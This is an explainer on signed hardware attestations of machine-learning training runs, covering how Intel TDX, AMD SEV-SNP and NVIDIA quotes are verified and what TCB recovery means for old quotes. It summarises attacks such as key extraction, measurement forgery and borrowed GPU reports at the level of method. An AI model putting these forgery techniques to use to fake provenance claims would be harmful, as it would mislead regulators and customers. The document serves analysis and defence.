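# What past training attestations are worth after an enclave vulnerability: revocation, TCB recovery and re-verification

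## What does a training attestation claim, and how is it checked?

A training attestation is a statement, signed by a computer's hardware, that a given machine-learning model came out of a given training program run on a given dataset. Companies often claim that a model learned only from licensed text, or that it went through the safety fine-tuning its documentation describes. Outsiders mostly have to take their word for it, because the data is confidential, the weights are valuable and the run is over. With an attestation, a regulator or customer relies on the company that made the chip instead of the company that trained the model. That works only as long as the chip does what its maker promised, and such chips have repeatedly failed to. How much an attestation is worth after such a failure is discovered depends on exactly what the hardware signed, who checked it and when.

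### Enclaves, measurements and quotes

An enclave is a part of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator can't read or change, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's older design, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), isolates a single program. Intel's newer design, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so an ordinary operating system and training code can run inside without a rewrite. "Enclave" is commonly used for both kinds, though strictly it refers to SGX, and the newer kind is called a "confidential virtual machine".

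For isolation to prove anything to a remote party, the hardware must also report what it isolated. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for attesting operations on large language models, describes how this works on TDX. When the host computer starts the virtual machine, the TDX module, Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines, computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the input changes, and this one is called the measurement. This step doesn't check whether the software is trustworthy, so if an operator starts an image that contains a backdoor, the hardware will record its hash as it would for any other image.

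Later, software inside the virtual machine requests a report and can include up to 64 bytes of its choice, called the report data. The processor combines these bytes with the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX module, and adds a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key inside the processor. Only the same machine can check this code, so the operator's host software passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small SGX enclave supplied by Intel, to make it verifiable on other machines. The Quoting Enclave checks the code and rejects the report if the host has tampered with it. Otherwise, it signs the contents with its attestation key to produce a quote.

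A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key made it. The attestation key never leaves the Quoting Enclave. A second key, specific to the machine, certifies it, and Intel issues a certificate for that machine key when the operator registers the machine. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the operator registers by sending Intel a manifest of the processors, which Intel's service uses to recognise genuine ones. The machine key's certificate chains to an Intel root certificate. AMD's processors do the equivalent work in a separate security processor on the chip, under a certificate chain that ends at AMD. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which they sign their own report about firmware and settings, under NVIDIA's chain. The attestation of a training run on an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs therefore depends on both vendors, and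 a serious flaw in either vendor's system is enough to put it in doubt.

### An example run, and the parties to it

In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes every weight of a model with 7 billion parameters. The run takes 20,000 steps inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX machine, with NVIDIA GPUs attached in confidential mode. The run ends on 1 December 2025, and the training program obtains a quote over the result. The machine has every security update that Intel had released by that day. The company files the quote, and various people want to rely on it in the following years.

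*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, January 2023) defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the verifier's finding. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly. In the example, the attester is the TDX machine with its GPUs, Intel and NVIDIA are the endorsers, the verifier might be an audit firm, and the relying party might be a regulator or a hospital that wants to buy the model. Someone also has to supply reference values, the hashes that a verifier should expect to see. For a training program, this means reading the source code, building it and publishing the hash of the build. Without that hash, the verifier can't tell whether a measurement matches the code that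 was reviewed.

Evidence can reach the relying party by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the verifier appraises the evidence once and signs a result, which the attester's owner then presents to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence itself and passes it to a verifier. The choice matters for a past training run in a way it hardly does elsewhere, because the evidence may need to be appraised again years later. If a hospital holds only an audit firm's signed finding from December 2025, it can't have the evidence reappraised in light of what people learned in 2027, as it could if it held the quote itself.

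### Going through the checks

Intel leaves it to the verifier to decide which checks to run. A careful one would go through these:

1. Signature chain. The verifier checks the signature on the quote, then each certificate up to the vendor's root. Success means that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote, or, put more cautiously, that someone holding a key certified by Intel did.
2. Revocation lists. These are vendor-signed lists of certificates that nobody should accept any longer. If a certificate in the chain appears on one, the check fails.
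3. Security versions. The hardware, microcode, firmware and software that must all work correctly for a quote to be true make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. Its updatable parts carry version numbers, which the vendor raises after fixing a security flaw. The verifier compares the machine's numbers with the vendor's current list of acceptable ones and arrives at a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".
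4. Measurement. The verifier compares the hash of the virtual machine image with the published reference value, and does the same for the TDX module and for the GPU's driver and firmware.
5. Report data. The verifier compares the 64 bytes with what they ought to be, given the model and dataset in question.

A fully patched machine does not always get the status "UpToDate". According to Intel, a patched SGX machine can still get "ConfigurationNeeded", for example because hyper-threading is on, or "SWHardeningNeeded", which means that the enclave's own code must contain certain defences. The verifier cannot tell from Intel's data whether the code contains them. In the example, assume that the machine got "UpToDate" on 1 December 2025.

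The quote doesn't include the revocation lists or the list of acceptable versions, so the verifier downloads them from the vendor. Together with the certificates, they are called collateral. Each piece of Intel's collateral currently expires 30 days after download, so a set downloaded on the day of the example run would have expired on 31 December. An attestation's signature, measurement and report data will still match in ten years unless the underlying cryptography is broken, but the results of the revocation and security version checks depend on when the verifier runs them.

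### What the training program adds

The measurement covers the software that started. It can't cover the final weights, which didn't exist yet, and it usually doesn't cover the dataset, which is too big to include in the image. The training program has to identify both in the report data.

For fine-tuning, PAL\*M defines the claim as an equation: the tuned model equals Opt(base model, tokenizer, settings, dataset), where Opt is a named procedure from a known set. The program hashes each of these items, including the tuned model and an identifier for the procedure. If the method trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) in place of the full model, the program hashes that too. PAL\*M describes the report data as these hashes strung together with the GPU's attestation token, the name of the operation and a challenge value. The report data holds only 64 bytes, and one SHA-256 hash takes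 up 32 of them, so a working program would hash the whole list once more, put that single hash into the report data, and store the list beside the quote. If the company loses the list, the quote still verifies, but nobody can tell what it attests to.

A training attestation always combines a hardware signature with a judgement about source code. The processor and the Quoting Enclave attest only that software with a certain measurement handed over certain bytes. A verifier can conclude that those bytes are the hashes of a dataset and of the weights trained on it only if somebody has read the software's source code and found that it hashes what it really used.

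The program also has to be careful about when it hashes. Large datasets stay on a disk that the operator controls, and a program that hashes the disk first and trains afterwards gives the operator time to swap files in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of reading it. Training usually reads records in random order, which would spoil an ordinary running hash, so the system uses a multiset hash. A function h turns each record b, joined to its index in the dataset, into an element of a large finite field, and the program multiplies these together:

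MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

where M_b counts how often b occurs in the collection M. A product comes out the same in any order, so every shuffle of the same dataset gives the same hash. The index is there so that the operator can't return record 7 when the program asked for record 12. One side effect is that the hash doesn't fix the order in which the records entered training. Anyone who later wants to recompute the run must get the order from somewhere else, such as a random seed among the attested settings.

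These steps add little time. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in about four and a half hours on an H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine. Measurement added 0.19% when the dataset was in protected memory and 1.4% when the program read it from disk. Producing the quote and the GPU token took about a second. The baseline was already a TDX machine, so these figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself. The fine-tuning also trained adapters, whereas the example run updates all the weights.

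### What the attestation leaves uncovered

A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether it contains what the company says it does. An attestation of one training run also doesn't show whether the company did other runs that it hasn't disclosed. Two other gaps are more technical, and each is the subject of a system published in 2026.

Some training work runs on a GPU outside the enclave. PAL\*M brings the GPU inside the protected boundary by using the GPU's token and an encrypted session between the GPU and the virtual machine. But many GPUs in use, including NVIDIA's A100, have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) presents a scheme for these GPUs, aimed at differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. The trainer caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The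 noise makes the model worse, so a company that promised to add it has a reason to leave it out.

In one scheme, an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine keeps the model state and generates the noise, while an ordinary GPU outside it computes the gradients. After the GPU submits its gradient for a step, code inside the enclave makes a secret random draw and, with probability p, recomputes the gradient and compares the two. The enclave issues a certificate at the end if it has found no mismatch and the accumulated rounding error is within the limit. A trainer who cheats on M steps by more than the rounding tolerance is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 10%, that is 99.5% for 50 steps but only 41% for five. The scheme added 4.4% to 14.9% to training time on the language tasks, whereas training entirely inside the processor's enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

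Checking only some of the gradients weakens the claim. In a run of 20,000 steps, about 18,000 would go unchecked. Ge and colleagues consider up to about 50 bad steps tolerable because the attacks they tried with that many gained less than one point of the task's score on most tasks, and about 2.3 on the worst. But their own theorem shows that, in the worst case, M bad steps out of T could multiply the privacy loss by about 2N√(M/T), where N is the number of training examples. That is large enough to leave no meaningful guarantee. The worst case would require a trainer to use the bad steps to expose one particular person, and they argue that a company trying to build a better model has little incentive to do that. The argument seems reasonable, but it depends on the trainer's motives, which someone reading the certificate years later can't check.

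The other gap is that the measurement describes the image only as it was at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug in PyTorch, the usual training library, halfway through a run and replaces the weights, the quote will still show the expected measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, which attests single operations inside a confidential virtual machine. A modified compiler routes every function call whose target is computed at run time through a small monitor, along with all memory writes except those to local variables on the stack. The monitor keeps four flags: the operation began, it finished, no forbidden write occurred, and no forbidden call occurred. The flags go into the report data with the input and output, and the verifier rejects the result unless all four are set.

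EVOLVE is still far from covering a run like the one in the example. The prototype on TDX handled inference by decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 megabytes, entirely on the CPU. On average, it made requests take 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The monitor can't detect writes on a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which the current design doesn't include. So a reader of the December 2025 quote has to assume that nobody hijacked the training program between its launch and its last step.

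All three systems also assume that the hardware works. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved the security of the PAL\*M protocol with Tamarin, an automated tool for such proofs, but they assumed that the TDX module and the Quoting Enclave are trustworthy and left out side channels and physical attacks. Leaving out physical attacks fits training attestations poorly, because the company making the claim may well own the machine and could tamper with it.

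### A login and a piece of evidence

Most of the machinery around quotes was developed to check a machine's current state, rather than to attest to past training. Typically, a bank's server checks that another machine is in a good state before dealing with it. The bank sends a nonce, an unpredictable number, and the other machine includes it in its quote. If the numbers match, the bank knows that the hardware signed the quote after the bank chose the nonce. This helps the bank establish freshness, which Birkholz and colleagues define as the claims still reflecting the latest state of the attester. The bank then opens the connection and has no further use for the quote. If Intel later announces a flaw, the bank can demand a new quote from a patched machine and disregard the old one.

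A hospital reading the example attestation in 2028 wants to know whether something was true on 1 December 2025, not the latest state of the attester, which may have been scrapped by then. The hospital can't find this out by requesting a new quote, because a quote from the same machine after patching would describe the patched machine and contain nothing about the training run. The company could train the model again and attest that, but this would be a separate run with its own weights.

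The date of an attestation also needs outside evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves have no trusted clock. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, suggests deriving the challenge from a timestamp because the eventual verifier isn't present during training. But anyone can write a timestamp for any day, so it is only as trustworthy as whoever supplied it. An unpredictable nonce is better because it shows that the quote was made after the nonce. It doesn't show how long after, so someone who obtained the attestation key in 2027 could sign a quote containing a nonce from 2025. To rule that out, the company would have had to give the quote or its hash to someone else at the time, for instance by recording it in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

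## How can a validly signed attestation turn out to be false?

A public log can show that a quote existed on 1 December 2025, but not that its contents were true. To conclude anything about the model, the hospital must also assume that the signing key never left the hardware, that the measurement describes the software that actually started, and that nobody outside the enclave altered the training program's memory before the program submitted its hashes. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, researchers broke each of these assumptions on fully updated machines.

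Most descriptions of such attacks involve a dishonest server operator attacking a customer's virtual machine. With a training attestation, the company that trained the model may own both the server and the virtual machine, and would be deceiving whoever reads the quote. For example, it might have trained on pirated books and want a quote that names a licensed dataset. The company needs a way to get that false statement signed, and spying on the virtual machine is of little use because the secrets inside are its own.

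### Flaws in firmware that the vendor can update

Like other software, the TDX module has bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel in the second and third quarters of 2025. Version 1.5 of the module is 34,862 lines longer than version 1.0, partly because it can move a running virtual machine to another server and nest one virtual machine inside another. The reviewers found one flaw that lets the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, take over a confidential virtual machine completely. Four others leak the module's confidential memory. All five were in the newest production release at the time, so even an operator who kept the module up to date would have had them.

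In its advisory of 10 February, Intel (2026) rated the takeover flaw 8.4 out of 10 for severity. Of the six flaws in the advisory, Intel considered only this one a threat to the integrity of data, as opposed to its secrecy or availability. An attacker needs privileged control of the host's software but no physical access, and a company has that control on any server it runs itself.

A company with full control of the virtual machine could swap the weights during training or change the list of hashes just before the program requested its quote. The signature would be genuine and the measurement would correctly identify the audited program, but the report data would be false.

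Intel told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities from module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 onwards, depending on the processor. The fix protects later runs but can't make an earlier quote reliable. Intel lists version 1.5.20 as affected. If the machine in the example ran that version, it was vulnerable on 1 December 2025, ten weeks before Intel's advisory, even though its status was "UpToDate".

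Once Intel raises the module's security version number for a fix, a reader can tell which quotes came from a vulnerable version, but not whether anyone exploited the flaw in a particular run. Google found no evidence of exploitation among its own confidential-computing customers. That is some reassurance about a model trained on Google's servers, where Google controls the hypervisor, but not about one that a company trained on its own servers with a hypervisor it could modify.

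A forger can also act after the training run. A machine that still has the old module in 2027 will produce quotes with the old version number, and unless someone logged the original quote in 2025, a forged one would look the same.

After the February flaws, Intel (2026) disclosed another set in the TDX module in August 2026 and again rated the advisory's severity high. Anyone who keeps an attestation on file for ten years should expect to learn that the firmware behind it was flawed.

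### A signing key taken from one machine

A validly signed attestation can be false if the signing key has leaked, because a forger with the key can sign one without running the audited program or any enclave. In *TEE.fail*, made public in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the machine key from an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate" and used it to certify their own attestation keys. They could then sign SGX and TDX quotes with any contents they chose, and the forged quotes passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. In 2020, the SGAxe attack had already extracted attestation keys from SGX processors using software alone.

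TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, and the team says hobbyists could do the work with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000, which made this kind of attack easier to dismiss as a laboratory exercise.

Someone who has extracted an attestation key can invent everything in a quote, including the measurement, the version numbers and the hashes of the dataset and weights, even if no training run took place. The key is a short piece of data, so the forger can copy it and sign on any computer, long after scrapping the server. In 2027, a company could forge an attestation for December 2025 using that month's version numbers. A verifier could expose this by asking for a log entry made in 2025, unless the company had already extracted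 the key before the claimed run.

A stolen key can sign only in the name of the machine it came from, but many machines may be exposed. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as platforms to which the research applies. Taking a key leaves no trace in later quotes, so the reader of a quote from one of these processors can't tell whether the machine's owner has taken its key. Intel can revoke the machine's certificate, but only after it learns that the key has been stolen.

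The underlying weakness has no patch. It lies in how the processor encrypts memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine of current processors through a microcode update. The researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

TEE.fail, which can forge a TDX quote on a fully patched server, was already public when the example run took place on 1 December 2025. Intel's data still gave such servers the best available status at that time.

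### A genuine key that signs a false measurement

A forger can also change what the hardware signs, without extracting the key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on TDX in *DDRop*. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. When their virtual machine asked for a report, the TDX module returned a valid report containing the wrong measurement.

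The parts for DDRop cost $159, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one brief visit to fit a small circuit board to the server's memory, and control of the hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. The rest of the attack runs in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas the earlier TEE.fail attack had only read data from one.

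TDX offers two levels of memory protection. At the default level, DDRop also lets an attacker read and tamper with other people's virtual machines. The stronger, optional level prevents the researchers' attack on a victim's memory, which helps cloud customers who distrust their provider, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they own. A company that wants a false training attestation would own the virtual machine. It could run a program that trains on one dataset and hashes another, and receive a quote with the measurement of the program that the auditors approved. The auditors' review of the source code would then be worthless, because that code never ran.

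DDRop exploits the lack of a check that the data the processor reads back from memory is the latest version written. Intel and AMD left out this check so that they could protect the large memories of modern servers. Firmware may be able to block particular uses of this gap, but closing it in general probably requires new hardware. The attack also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, although DDRop demonstrates forged attestation only on TDX.

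On AMD, an attacker can forge valid attestation reports without physical tampering. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, presents a software-only attack that does this and can also read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine. In tests described in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless image. Reading and writing another virtual machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the BIOS and needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card, all of which a company with its own GPU server already has.

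The team tested a single processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but it had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine whose BIOS it could change. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in December. Some of the same researchers had already found two other attacks, Fabricked and RMPocalypse, that corrupt the memory-protection table during startup. Mior exploits a separate flaw and worked both before and after AMD fixed Fabricked.

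AMD does have ways of marking fixed machines. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD's notice about an earlier flaw, lists a minimum version number for each processor series, which a verifier can check for in the attestation report. AMD dates the fix for the EPYC 9004 series to 15 December 2025. If the example run had taken place on one of those machines on 1 December, its report would have shown the older number even if the owner had kept the machine fully up to date. As with the TDX module, a reader can learn from the number that the machine was exposed, but not whether its owner exploited the flaw.

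Both DDRop and Mior need a real processor to sign the quote, so backdating is somewhat harder than with a stolen key. A quote from a machine with 2027 firmware would contain version numbers that didn't exist in 2025. To avoid this, the forger would need to keep a machine without updates, which takes foresight but very little effort.

### Leaks of secrets

Many attacks on enclaves only reveal data. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, is one of these. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can recover parts of the saved state of an AMD confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News reported that the team obtained a disk-encryption key in one test. The attack also exposes AMD's decrypted microcode and memory reserved for low-level system firmware. AMD lists microcode updates dated 12 August 2026 and platform firmware planned for November.

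Intel has had comparable problems. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responded to research claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines by watching how they use shared parts of the processor. Intel answered that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines for code inside the enclave. Each program's protection therefore depends on whoever wrote it.

A leak doesn't by itself make an attestation false. Reading the weights halfway through training doesn't change them, so the final hash is still correct. If the company that trained the model reads them, it learns nothing new. A hospital that cares about where the model came from could accept a quote from a machine exposed to Skyfall, but patients whose records were in the dataset would have reason to worry.

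A leak can let someone forge or alter something if the leaked secret was what prevented it, as with a signing key. TEE.fail only read memory, but that memory included a machine key. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes another example in the TPM, a component that stores keys and signs statements about how a computer started. A local attacker with elevated privileges may be able to use a timing leak in the TPM to falsify attestation keys.

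What a leak can expose depends partly on the vendor's design. Intel's Quoting Enclave runs on the same processor as other software, so a leak from that processor may expose the keys that sign its quotes. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor, and the secrets recovered in Skyfall don't include that processor's signing key.

The training program may also depend on secrets of its own, such as the key to an encrypted disk where it saves its progress in case of a crash. An operator who has that key can decrypt the saved weights, edit them and encrypt them again. After a crash, the program will resume from the edited weights unless it checks them against a hash that the operator couldn't change. Without that check, the final quote would identify the finished model correctly, but the claim that it came from the attested training procedure would be false. Tampering with the dataset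 on the disk would achieve less in a system like PAL\*M, where a changed record would change the dataset's hash.

The spot checks that Ge and colleagues proposed for ordinary GPUs depend even more on secrecy, because the trainer mustn't know in advance which gradients the enclave will recompute. If a leak exposed the state of the random number generator, the trainer could predict the selection and cheat only on the other steps, with no chance of detection. This attack is hypothetical, but the scheme runs on SEV-SNP, the platform that Skyfall affects.

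After a leak, somebody has to reread the training program and list the secrets it relied on. Secrets that mattered only during the run, such as the random selection, can't affect a finished run if they leak a year later. A leaked signing key can still undermine the run's attestation, because an attacker can use the key for as long as anyone accepts its signatures.

### A GPU report borrowed from another machine

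In the example, the GPUs did most of the computation, and NVIDIA's signed report is supposed to show that they ran in confidential mode. Chuang and colleagues found they could present such a report from a different computer as their own, and so pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no enclave protection.

Everything in the borrowed report was true. It described a genuine GPU with approved firmware and settings, but that GPU was in another machine and took no part in the work. The researchers needed the forged TDX attestation from the first part of their research and a report from some other confidential GPU. They didn't have to break a GPU or steal a key from one.

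The forged TDX quote was essential because software links the two reports. In PAL\*M, the training program adds the GPU's token to the report data. If the processor's quote is genuine, the reader can rely on the audited program to have obtained the token from the GPU it was using, but someone who forges the quote can include a token from any GPU. The NVIDIA signature on the example attestation therefore doesn't protect against a failure on the Intel side. Updating the GPU's firmware wouldn't change this, because the fault isn't in the GPU.

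Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related problem in live connections, where a client can check a legitimate server's evidence and still send its data to a malicious server (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The researchers tried seven methods of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

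An archived training quote is less exposed to this, because there is no connection to divert and its report data identifies particular weights. Anyone who copies the company's quote gets only an attestation of the company's model. But a GPU report describes firmware and settings that are the same on thousands of GPUs, so someone can easily substitute one GPU's report for another's. Independent records of which GPUs were in the server at the time would help detect a substitution if the report identifies the individual GPU.

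### Why "physical attacks are out of scope" is a weaker answer here

Intel and AMD have both said that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attackers that a product is supposed to withstand. Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its earlier statement that attacks of this type are out of scope. For the same reason, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations. AMD's earlier *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also treated an attack that required access to the motherboard as out of scope. Intel's existing statement seems to cover DDRop as well.

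The vendors' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing. They stated the limits openly, and they accepted weaker memory encryption so that they could protect much more memory, which customers wanted. Chuang and colleagues note that the older SGX design on client hardware could protect 512 megabytes, while the server design can protect up to a terabyte. Large data centres also have guards, cameras and staff who need a reason to open a server. A big cloud provider would gain little from forging one customer's training attestation and could lose a great deal if caught.

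This reasoning depends on the operator and the customer being different parties. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and from who controls the data. When a company trains a model on its own server, it both runs the chip and controls the data. The locks on the server room then keep out other people but not the company, which is the party the hospital is worried about.

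De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders among the ways an attacker might reach a cloud server. An owner needs none of these, because it can open its own machine at any time and work on it for as long as necessary, with no victim using the machine who might notice. The parts cost $159, a tiny fraction of the price of a GPU server, and a false attestation might win a contract or satisfy a regulator. Chuang and colleagues point to the same problem in blockchain systems, where people use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, even though the hardware's designers assumed the operator would provide physical security. Some of those systems have begun to require proof that a machine is in a known data centre.

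How far the example attestation can be trusted depends largely on who owned the server. If the company rented it from a large cloud provider, a physical forgery would have required help from inside the provider or some other way past its security. If the company owned the server, the quote offers little protection against a determined forger, and this was already true when the company filed it.

A vendor may also fix flaws that it places outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that might let someone with physical access run arbitrary code on the security processor. AMD placed it outside the threat model but released mitigations, along with a bit in the platform information that indicates the fix. In the package for the EPYC 7003 series, the boot loader's version number stayed the same, so a verifier that checked only that number would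 miss the update. Mior, by contrast, falls within AMD's threat model even though the attacker has to modify the BIOS, because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS.

### The failures compared

In this table, a backdated forgery is a quote that would pass as one from December 2025 if nobody had logged the original at the time.

| Failure | Can someone forge quotes later and backdate them? | One machine or a whole product line? | Does any mark separate true quotes from false ones? | Does the vendor treat the attack as in scope? |
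|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in updatable firmware (TDX module, February 2026) | Yes, on a machine that still has the old version | Every machine with a vulnerable version | No; version numbers can show only which quotes came from exposed machines | Yes |
| Stolen signing key (TEE.fail) | Yes, on any computer | Each stolen key covers one machine, but the whole line is open to theft | No | No |
| False measurement through physical tampering (DDRop) | Yes, on a machine that the forger has kept on old firmware | Each machine needs its own device, but the whole line is open to the attack | No | No, going by Intel's general position on physical attacks |
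| False measurement through software (Mior) | Yes, on an unpatched machine | AMD's Zen 5 line, and possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | No; a raised version number would show only exposure | Yes |
| Leak of secrets (Skyfall) | Only if the leak includes a signing key | Potentially every unpatched machine of an affected type | The leak alone makes no quote false; otherwise it depends on the secret | Yes; AMD issued fixes |
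| Borrowed GPU report | Yes, together with a forged processor quote | Any GPU that can supply a genuine report | Only independent records of which GPUs were in the machine | Depends on how the forger broke the processor's attestation |

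## What changes when a vendor raises the required security version?

On 5 December 2026, two verifiers can check the example quote against data signed by Intel, and one can get "UpToDate" and the other "OutOfDate" without either making a mistake. The company filed the quote a year earlier, and the quote's signature still verifies. But Intel has since raised the security version it requires of the TDX module, and for a year after such a change it offers verifiers both the old requirement and the new one.

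Intel raises the required security version through a process it calls TCB recovery. Intel fixes the flaw, raises the security version numbers of the fixed components and publishes data that lets verifiers tell fixed machines from unfixed ones. Verifiers check a quote from a finished training run the same way as one from a running server, but patching the machine later cannot change the version numbers in the old quote.

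### How Intel carries out a recovery

Intel aims for two TCB recoveries a year. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists three in the nine months from May 2025 to February 2026, numbered TCB-R 19, 20 and 21. TCB-R 21 covers only TDX and addresses flaws in the TDX module, including those Google found in its review.

The operator first installs the fix. For TCB-R 21 this is a new TDX module, which some hypervisors can load while virtual machines keep running, but others need a server restart. For TCB-R 20, many servers also needed new microcode that only a BIOS update could deliver, so their operators had to wait for the manufacturer to release one.

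The fixed component usually carries a higher security version number, separate from its release number. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel describes the security version number as a measure of the component's "security worthiness". The number also limits downgrades, because the processor won't load microcode with a lower number than the microcode already running. This check alone doesn't stop an owner from restarting the machine with an older BIOS.

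Intel then signs a new version of a file called TCB Info. There is one for each type of processor platform, and it contains a list of TCB levels, with the best first. Each level consists of a set of minimum version numbers, a date and a status. To judge a TDX quote, the verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level for which all of these hold:

c_i ≥ C_i for i = 1, …, 16

p ≥ P

t_j ≥ T_j for each TDX component j

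The capital letters are the level's minimums. The c values are the versions of the platform's microcode and firmware, and p is the version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel enclave that signs with the machine key. The verifier reads the c values and p from the machine's certificate. The t values are the versions of the TDX components, which the verifier reads from the quote. A machine fails a level if any value is below its minimum.

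A 2022 sample from Intel has two levels that differ only in P. The first requires at least version 11 and has the status "UpToDate". The second requires at least version 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". A machine with version 10 that meets every other requirement fails the first level but matches the second, so it is out of date. With version 4 it would match neither, and the verifier would have to treat it as unsupported.

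For newer TDX modules, the verifier also looks up the module's version in a separate part of TCB Info. It checks the Quoting Enclave's version against another list. A server with up-to-date microcode can therefore fail because its module is old, as happens to the example quote under TCB-R 21.

Some recoveries also require a new certificate for the machine. If the fix changed a component in the BIOS, the operator has to register the machine with Intel again and download a certificate for its new versions. Intel says the machine can't produce quotes at the new level until this is done. A status of "OutOfDate" can therefore mean that the operator has installed the fix but hasn't yet obtained the new certificate.

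### What the statuses mean for an old quote

Intel documents six statuses for its verification service, Trust Authority. Four are for machines with the latest patches. "UpToDate" means no known advisory applies, and the other three are "ConfigurationNeeded", "SWHardeningNeeded" and a combination of the two. The remaining statuses, "OutOfDate" and "OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded", are for machines that lack a patch.

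Someone reviewing a "SWHardeningNeeded" result years later can sometimes check more than the verifier could at the time. The measurement identifies the training program, so anyone who still has the source code can look for the required defences. No similar check will help with a "ConfigurationNeeded" result if a risky hardware setting was on during the run.

A machine that lacks a fix for a crash gets the same "OutOfDate" status as one that lacks the fix for a complete takeover. TCB Info can include the numbers of the relevant security advisories with each level. These are often more useful than the status to someone reading an old attestation, because the reader can use them to tell whether the missing fix was for a leak or for something like the takeover flaw. For the example quote under TCB-R 21, the list should include the takeover flaw's advisory.

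The list of advisories that a verifier receives can be incomplete. Intel found that its verification library left out those attached to the TDX module, so a verifier might receive five advisories instead of seven. The problem appeared with TCB-R 18 in November 2024 and continued with TCB-R 20. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025. The status was correct throughout, but anyone who kept only the library's output from that period may be missing the advisories that matter for a TDX machine.

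### Why patched firmware signs with a new key

Intel prevents a machine from reporting false microcode and firmware versions by making the machine's keys depend on the versions installed. According to *TEE*, an Intel presentation about SGX (Anati, 2016), the processor derives keys from a root key using a one-way function that takes the security versions as an input, so the keys change when a version goes up.

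A chain of hashes is a simple way to get such keys. If K_v is the key for version v and H is a hash function, the chain is:

K_(v−1) = H(K_v)

Firmware at version 5 has K_5 and can compute K_4 by hashing once and K_3 by hashing twice. Firmware at version 3 can't compute K_4 or K_5, because that would mean reversing the hash. Anati described the same asymmetry for the keys an enclave uses to encrypt stored data. New firmware can still read data stored under old firmware, but not the reverse.

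Unpatched firmware can't sign as if it were patched, because Intel's certificate for the new versions belongs to a machine key that the old firmware can't compute. Someone who extracted the old key through a flaw that the update fixes can't use it to pass as a patched machine either. A bank that requires the new level can trust the server's quotes again.

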